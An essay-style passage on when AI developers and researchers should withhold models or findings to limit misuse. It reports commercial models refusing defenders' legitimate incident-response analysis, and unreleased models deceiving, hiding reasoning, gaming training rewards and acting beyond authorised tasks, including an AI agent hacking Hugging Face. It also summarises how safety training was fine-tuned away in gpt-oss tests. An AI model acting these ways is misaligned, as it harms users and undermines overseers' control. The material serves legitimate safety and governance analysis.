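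The Grover team and OpenAI behaved more alike than their arguments suggest. The Grover team published its code and the smaller versions of the model, but gave the largest version only to researchers who applied and passed a check. More than 30 teams received it. The Grover team released it to everyone several months later, after other large language models had become public. The main difference was that any researcher could apply for the largest Grover, whereas OpenAI shared its largest model with partners it selected.

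### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It tested beforehand how dangerous someone else could make the larger one, instead of releasing the models in stages. It did this because, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), attackers can retrain an open model to ignore its safety training, and OpenAI can't then add safeguards or revoke access. The original version's refusal rate on harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

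In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in biology and hacking.

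They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal on average. Extra training in hacking made little difference, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints.

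OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not raise the model to that level. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not be a significant advance, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss.

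This was much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in February 2019, because the researchers collected it before the release and tried to produce the worst case. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But their retraining may have been weaker than a real attacker's could be. They used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests also measured harmless skills that an attacker would need, not the ability to carry out an attack. Everyone who ran the main study worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

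Wallace and colleagues warn against comparing each new model only with those already available. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and developers release any model that raises the best score by at most three points. After ten releases the score could be 70, even though no single developer raised it much. The 40 papers that each made voice fraud slightly cheaper added up in the same way. OpenAI's question about the High level guards against this, as long as the company keeps to that limit even after a competitor has passed it.

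### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Another way to limit misuse is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text, with open weights in February 2025. The team feared that the model could help people design or alter dangerous viruses, so it left out of the training data the genetic sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The team could then publish the model for other biological research without first deciding whom to trust with it.

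An attacker could train the published model on the sequences that were filtered out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests this on Evo 2 by comparing the model's abilities before and after such training, including how well it predicts the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to protein models, and compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. It also considers how much computing power an attacker needs to recover the lost abilities. This is a sensible way to judge a filter meant to make misuse harder, since one that takes a year to undo is worth far more than one that takes an afternoon.

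Developers should also check that a filter has an effect, as OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows. The company halved the amount of some biological training data, yet gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues saw a possible upside, since an attacker who put the data back might not gain much either. Halving general biology data is a much milder step than removing a whole class of viruses, so this result doesn't show how well the exclusion in Evo 2 works.

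### Restricted access in 2026

A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so that they could use it for defence. Independent evidence of the danger came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network there.

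Such a restriction gives defenders a head start, as OpenAI had hoped to do with GPT-2, but here vetted users get the strongest model immediately while everyone else waits. The sooner other models catch up, the less the head start helps. By December 2026, two later OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody was actively defending it. Sixteen months earlier, neither o3 nor the altered gpt-oss could break into much simpler networks without hints. Evidence that one open model is safe to release can therefore be out of date for the next one within 16 months.

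The US government influenced some release decisions in 2026. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

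In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. OpenAI explained in 2019 which misuses of GPT-2 it feared and published its partners' findings, so critics could dispute its reasoning. Critics can't dispute the reasoning for a government request unless they know the evidence behind it.

### Doubts about the model's own behaviour

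OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over concerns about the model's own behaviour. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, both of which can occur without a malicious user.

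In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared an unreliable model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. In the same analogy, misuse is more like a bank robber driving a car that works perfectly. Vetting customers may prevent misuse, but it doesn't make the model reliable, so an honest company with permission to use it could still find that it had deleted files or entered systems without authorisation.

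Keeping a model private also protects against misuse better than against bad behaviour by the model itself. Outsiders can misuse a private model only if someone steals it or breaks into the company's systems. But the developer's own staff still train, test and use the model, so it can still behave badly. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that unreleased models had been responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

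Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. They were mainly concerned about control, because the models had become better at earning rewards in training without doing what their developers wanted, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

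The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, but they weren't necessarily all worried employees, and Mills doesn't estimate how many staff "many" means. The staff's views are still relevant to misuse because the advances that worried them included stronger cybersecurity abilities. A model can be both dangerous in a criminal's hands and hard for its developer to control, and restricting who may use it addresses only the first problem.

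A spokesperson for OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back a model even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. One proposal under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer outsiders products based on them, in fields such as science and mathematics.

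### Commercial reasons for holding work back

Companies also withhold research to stay ahead of competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff said the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Such an embargo could incidentally delay misuse, but a paper's value to a competitor is a poor measure of its danger. A cheaper way to train models might be valuable to rivals but of little use to criminals, while the reverse could be true of a way to bypass safeguards.

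It is often hard to tell which motive is behind a decision. By offering GPT-3 as a service, OpenAI could detect misuse and charge for access. In Mills' report, employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release too much. Commercial pressure reportedly led Google DeepMind to publish too little. A company that talks about safety may therefore have a commercial reason either to release a model or to withhold it.

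Who a developer keeps out, and for how long, can indicate why it is withholding a model. A developer worried about misuse has reason to share the work with defenders and independent researchers, as OpenAI and the Grover team did in 2019, and to reconsider when the risk changes. A developer worried about competitors would want to keep out rival researchers, however trustworthy, until what they could learn no longer mattered commercially. A developer worried about the model's behaviour would make even trusted users wait until it had fixed the problem. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits this last pattern, and that explanation is easier to believe because the company gave up a planned product. These signs are only suggestive, since a company can have several motives at once.

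### How a company's decision differs from an author's

A large company can investigate misuse far more thoroughly than most authors. OpenAI recruited four institutions to study GPT-2 and later spent heavily on attacking its own gpt-oss. The Grover team checked applicants for its model by hand, which Zellers found time-consuming. Jeremy Howard set out the case for releasing GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but declined to say whether OpenAI should have released it. He agreed that a proper analysis needs people from several disciplines and a deep knowledge of related fields.

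Companies also can't as easily use some of the reasons researchers give for not acting on misuse. A company can't easily say that a finished model is too early to assess, or that it has no control over a service it runs. It can still argue that one contribution makes little difference, but it can test that claim, as OpenAI did when it measured how much gpt-oss added to the models already available.

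The company developing a model usually chooses the tests, judges the results and benefits from the release. The gpt-oss model card lists the outside experts' recommendations that OpenAI adopted and those it did not, so readers can check how the company responded to the advice. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

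In a staged release, the developer normally picks who gets early access, so outside testers may fear losing it if they publish embarrassing results. As a partial remedy, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose the testers. Zellers, who was uncomfortable that his team had made up its own rules for Grover, suggested that the research community study a smaller version of a risky model and that reviewers vote on whether to release the full one. A vote would make the decision less one-sided, but reviewers would need evidence about possible attackers, some of which might be too sensitive to share widely.

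Individual researchers also have less say in a company than in academia. Academics who worry about misuse can usually leave out a detail or keep their code private if their co-authors agree. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe to release has to persuade executives, and some who doubted they could do so spoke to Axios instead.

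## Whether withholding research reduces misuse, and which rules researchers support

Withholding a paper or model reduces misuse only if some malicious people would not have got the capability another way. It can also increase misuse, because people who build defences may need the same information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined which effect is likely to be larger. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a paper that slightly helps criminals may still be worth publishing.

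### What publication gives attackers

A publication adds little if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the possibility that another research group will publish the same result, because every group could then justify publishing by pointing to the others. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

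A paper can help attackers only if they read it and are able to use it. Some never look at research papers, and others lack the money or expertise they would need. Research on defences can also help attackers, since the design of a detector may reveal how to evade it.

The people who gain most from a release are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range differs for each part of a release. A new idea helps highly skilled groups that had almost reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

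*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks these parts by availability, from a bare idea through pseudocode and a detailed paper to trained models, source code and a ready-made product. Hagendorff expected ready-made software and manuals to reduce the skill that misuse requires, which he calls "deskilling". If he is right, withholding the code protects people only until somebody builds an easy-to-use tool from the paper.

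### What publication gives defenders

A paper can help defenders by giving them an idea for a protection or warning them that they need one, but only if it tells them something new. In AI the defender is often a large technology company, whose own researchers may well make the discovery first. A warning is also redundant if there is only one way to misuse a technology and it is obvious.

Even when the information is new to defenders, they benefit only if enough people work on the problem and a solution exists. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how a system works. Detection may be enough to stop an attack, or it may come too late. Someone also has to put the solution into practice. The owner of a website can fix its code for every visitor at once, but a fix that requires millions of people to change their behaviour could take years.

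### Why habits from software security may not carry over

Many arguments for publishing AI research come from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker first and publish the details later. Shevlane and Dafoe think this custom makes sense in that field. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy gives little protection.

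Other fields have no such easy remedy. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete fix was to replace each affected building's whole lock system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better bunkers against nuclear attack.

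Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that can't be fixed like a software flaw. Software might detect artificial voices, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing power and deal with false alarms about real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The developers of the news generator Grover found that after their detector filtered out the fake articles it could catch, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many new examples.

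People have used the security analogy to argue for releasing models, some believing the models are harmless and others believing they are dangerous. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first thought models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous, so he criticised OpenAI for delaying its release. When his own team published a similar model, he accepted that such models were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them.

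The objection to the analogy is weaker for AI that breaks into computers, because such AI exploits flaws that programmers can patch, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

### A hundred would-be misusers

Whether withholding a method reduces misuse depends on how many people would get it anyway and how many of them a defence would stop. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a method, 80 of them would get it even if researchers withheld it, and nobody will build a defence unless it is published. If the researchers withhold the method, 80 people misuse it. If they publish, all 100 have it, but the defence stops some of them. Publishing therefore reduces misuse only if the defence stops more than 20 of the 100.

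| Would get the method anyway | Defence if the authors withhold it | Publishing reduces misuse if the new defence stops |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | More than 20% |
| 95 | None | More than 5% |
| 30 | None | More than 70% |
| 80 | Stops 30% | More than 44% |
| 80 | As good as after publication | Impossible |

The result depends heavily on who counts as getting the method anyway. Suppose 50 of the 80 would get it only from another group's paper. Researchers who can't influence that group would need a defence that stops more than 20% of misuse. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide test, however, only 30 people would count as having the method anyway, so the defence would have to stop more than 70%.

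Private warnings can remove the security case for publishing. If 80 people could attempt an attack when the research is withheld and 100 could when it is published, publishing adds 20 potential attackers. When researchers can get an equally good defence by warning defenders privately, publishing can't reduce misuse, however good that defence is. It can reduce misuse only if the defence requires people whom the researchers can't identify or reach privately.

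The people who depend on publication may also do less damage than the others. If each of the 20 does a tenth as much harm as each of the 80, publishing raises potential harm only from 80 units to 82, and a defence that stops 2.5% of the total is enough to offset the increase. But this assumes the defence works equally well against everyone. If it stops only the 20 who depend on publication, it can at best bring the harm back down to 80.

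Defences take time as well. Suppose one arrives six months after publication and then stops half of all misuse. Publishing leads to 100 active misusers for those six months and 50 afterwards, compared with 80 throughout if the work is withheld. The total harm from publishing stays above the total from withholding until the tenth month, when the later reduction has made up for the early increase.

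### Whom withholding delays

In reality, the 80 would not all get the method on the first day, and defenders might have to wait for it too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these delays for an AI model with both helpful and harmful uses. Sophisticated attackers can steal a withheld model, copy its abilities through a hosted service or use a foreign rival. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some with few resources.

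The developer has four options. It can keep the model on a controlled service, give selected defenders early access before a public release, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each option by its total effect on society:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the benefit at time t, including privacy, competition and local control. H(t) is the expected harm, including opportunistic misuse, and it rises faster and faster as attackers' capabilities pull ahead of defenders'. The integral adds up benefits minus harms over all future time, and the factor e^(−ρt) gives later effects less weight. With Commey's baseline discount rate, ρ = 0.35 a year, an effect one year away counts about 70% as much as an immediate one. The final term, I, is a one-time penalty for lasting losses, chiefly those that arise because nobody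 can recall published weights.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute for a withheld model. In the baseline case, the average wait is about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year, 61% of these attackers and 50% of defenders are expected to have a substitute. Releasing the model immediately would give everyone in both groups access, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. This illustrates the main result, that withholding a model delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster and the model is equally useful to both.

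That isn't enough to justify a release, because opportunistic attackers with no substitute gain the full 100 points, more than either other group. The result also reverses if defenders are the faster group. In one of Commey's counterexamples, release adds 82 points for sophisticated attackers and 22 for defenders.

Early access for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start gives defenders an 11% chance of success, and an unlimited head start would barely raise that chance.

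Commey compared the four options in the baseline case and in 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

| Option | Baseline score | Combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions for illustration, so the percentages aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it was almost level with safeguarded release at 33.4%. Its share also rose with the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that range to 38.2% in the highest. Nobody has measured how many attackers a public release would enable, so researchers can't yet use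 the model to settle any real decision.

A developer who claims that withholding "buys time" needs evidence of how long a particular group would take to get a usable substitute. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that, on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey points out that such a gap between release dates does not measure that delay. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that month, are free to download, but its developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which a small hospital or a lone fraudster would struggle to do.

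### The case for openness

Outsiders can't properly check a model that is withheld from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that open weights let more people evaluate a model, test it for vulnerabilities and improve it. Outsiders could also check a developer's claim that a model is too dangerous to release, which they otherwise have to take on trust.

Missing weights also slow ordinary research. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined papers on models trained on satellite imagery and found that 39% released no weights. About half of these came with public code, but other researchers would have to retrain those models before using them or comparing them with others. The audit recommends that authors release weights under a named licence or explain why they can't. It doesn't establish how many withheld weights over misuse,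 but withholding them for that reason would create the same obstacle.

Wider access matters for fairness and for defence. The 2026 safety report warns that poorer regions risk missing out on AI's benefits without open weights. Defenders can also be unable to use commercial models in an emergency. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but according to Commey, these refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. A private emergency service for vetted responders might have worked as well, but the team needed a working model immediately.

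Developers can also benefit commercially from secrecy, and they aren't the ones harmed when defenders lack the withheld research. Publishing research also makes dangerous projects harder to hide, because it gives outsiders some idea of what a laboratory is doing.

Publishing makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are too few to represent the field, but the result suggests that published claims may go unchecked.

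### The case for restraint

If a model's danger is uncertain, withholding it lets the developer decide later whether to release it. Once the weights are published, nobody can withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy gets safety updates, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains.

Pre-release tests may also understate what people will eventually do with a model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that users can remove a model's safeguards, train it on dangerous material such as virology papers, and add later improvements that take it well beyond the abilities its developers tested. Amateurs might be able to use a model with expert-level knowledge of virology to engineer catastrophic weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that releasing the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

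Publishing an attack improves security only if there is a defence against it, and some attacks have none. Shevlane and Dafoe note that scientists have never produced a vaccine for HIV despite knowing a lot about the virus. In the example of 100 misusers, a publication that helps people make a comparable pathogen might lead to a defence that stops almost nobody, so it would add 20 people, any one of whom could cause a disaster. Averages are a poor guide to such a risk, and the fact that most of the 80 were already dangerous doesn't justify adding more people.

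Restraint also doesn't require certainty that a model is dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that open weights have clear benefits and can advance safety research, but objects to promising openness before anyone has tested the model and weighed the drawbacks. The 2026 safety report says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

The disagreement is therefore about capable models whose danger is unclear. Because a release is irreversible, it seems better to restrict access to these models at first, as long as defenders can get access quickly. Commey's baseline result also supports restricting access first, though only by a small margin. The worst arrangement would keep out small defenders while well-resourced attackers find a substitute, which could easily happen if a developer gives access only to its largest customers.

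### What researchers supported in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked machine learning researchers about publication rules. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages and before NeurIPS asked for impact statements.

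In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should hold a pre-publication review of work with some chance of doing harm (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The survey described this review as a strong norm or policy of having "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethics of publishing. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. The question didn't mention letting someone else block a paper, which is harder to agree to than a serious discussion.

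The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. 84% said that authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The other 78% could also answer that authors need a very strong reason not to share the model, or that sharing it is merely encouraged, so they didn't necessarily favour secrecy. Each person was asked about only three of seven parts, chosen at random, so each percentage is based on answers from at most about 225 people.

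Following these preferences would still allow some kinds of misuse. If researchers publish the method and withhold the model, they hinder people who can't afford to train their own, but highly skilled groups can still copy the idea.

The results are seven years old and predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how the debate began than of current opinion. Later surveys have covered related subjects. In the 2024 survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers said what worried them and who should be responsible, but a worried researcher may still oppose limits on publication. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025) is about how conferences handle reviews and rejected papers. Researchers' concern about bias against resubmitted papers is an obstacle to the proposal that authors disclose earlier ethics flags.

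### Rules for deciding what to withhold

One recent case shows what a carefully planned restriction involves. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in computer studies that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that the screening missed them. The project began when team members were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so an outside prompt played a part, as it had for the drug researchers who discovered that their software could find poisons.

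Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, developed patches for the screening software, and delayed publication until the patches were widely in use. In this situation, a private warning gives defenders what they need without helping more attackers. This was possible because DNA companies are a point of control, so updating their software can protect everyone. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* concedes that the comparison with software security "isn't perfect", since the team was looking for weaknesses before anyone had exploited them.

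The journal Science rejected the first version of the study because it was too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who co-wrote the study, wasn't surprised, because replication by malicious people was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". To resolve this, the team published the paper and entrusted the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and IBBIS can declassify it when the risk falls.

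Other proposals apply to many papers rather than one. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, makes six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Authors should report more about their work's purpose, consequences and computing costs, and discuss possible harms with colleagues. Research leaders should review those harms early and praise people who point them out. Conferences and journals should assess how well authors discuss the consequences, and set up a separate review for dangerous papers.

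In July 2026, Navaie proposed a "disclosure ladder" with four levels for research on AI safety and alignment. Authors can publish everything, publish with dangerous details removed, share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, or announce that the material exists and release it later. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, with limits on publication at the top level. The levels are based on what the work could enable rather than its authors' intentions.

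| | 2021 recommendations | Disclosure ladder | AI-designed proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Conference or journal, after a separate expert review | A committee for each restriction | An expert committee at IBBIS, for each request |
| What they can withhold | Parts of the paper, code or, in serious cases, the whole paper | Model weights, prompts, attack details and other sensitive material | Hazardous data and software |
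| Who can see it | Vetted people, or everyone after a delay | Vetted people, or everyone after a delay | Approved researchers who sign an agreement |
| Status | Advice | Untested proposal | In operation |

Impact statements were often short and vague, and few authors offered a mitigation. The Partnership on AI wants reviewers to judge how well a paper discusses its impacts, much as they judge its coverage of earlier research. A separate multidisciplinary panel would judge the danger. The panel shouldn't rely only on the risks that authors list, because honest authors would then be more likely to have their papers rejected than those who kept quiet. Authors would focus on what their own work adds and cite other work for risks shared by a whole field, to discourage generic statements.

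This last rule gives authors a reason to play down their contribution, as the Partnership on AI acknowledges. It could also let through a small improvement that finally makes a harmful use practical, which the separate review is meant to catch. The panel would have little power over a paper already online as a preprint. Reviews by research leaders could happen early enough to avoid that problem, but the Partnership on AI can't require them.

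Navaie's committee addresses a different failure, which is that no record binds authors to what they promised. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. They complete a form that covers who could misuse the material, how likely and harmful misuse is, what mitigations are feasible, which level of the ladder applies, and when to reconsider. Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The members sign a public log, and appeals go to a second committee with at least half its members new to the case. A company that cited safety as an excuse to protect its products would have to invent a threat and find named people to endorse it.

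However, the committee meets only when somebody proposes to restrict something, so researchers who publish everything without considering misuse never go before it. The process therefore guards against unjustified secrecy, whereas most researchers who wrote impact statements had the opposite problem. In company laboratories, an internal safety team can also replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, although Navaie still requires a named external reviewer when the research claims to reduce catastrophic risks. Navaie has tested whether raters agree when they score published papers against the wider code of practice, but not whether such committees make good decisions.

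The access scheme for the protein study deals best with what happens after publication. It relies on signed agreements rather than vague requests to use the work "with care", and IBBIS has an endowment to keep it running and a plan to hand it over to another organisation if IBBIS closes. But the scheme depended on a team that noticed the danger and was willing to work on defences for ten months before going public. Few doctoral students could pay for a permanent archive or persuade an industry to patch its software.

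The rules would work better together. Reviewers or research leaders could identify papers whose authors had missed a danger, a committee could justify and record any restriction, and a shared archive could handle requests for the withheld material. This would fit the 2019 survey responses fairly well, since most respondents accepted some form of review and insisted on public methods more than on public models. The workload also looks manageable if limited to serious cases. In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for harmful applications. If each had needed a committee with two outside members, the conference would have had to fill 152 places, and one person could have filled several of them.
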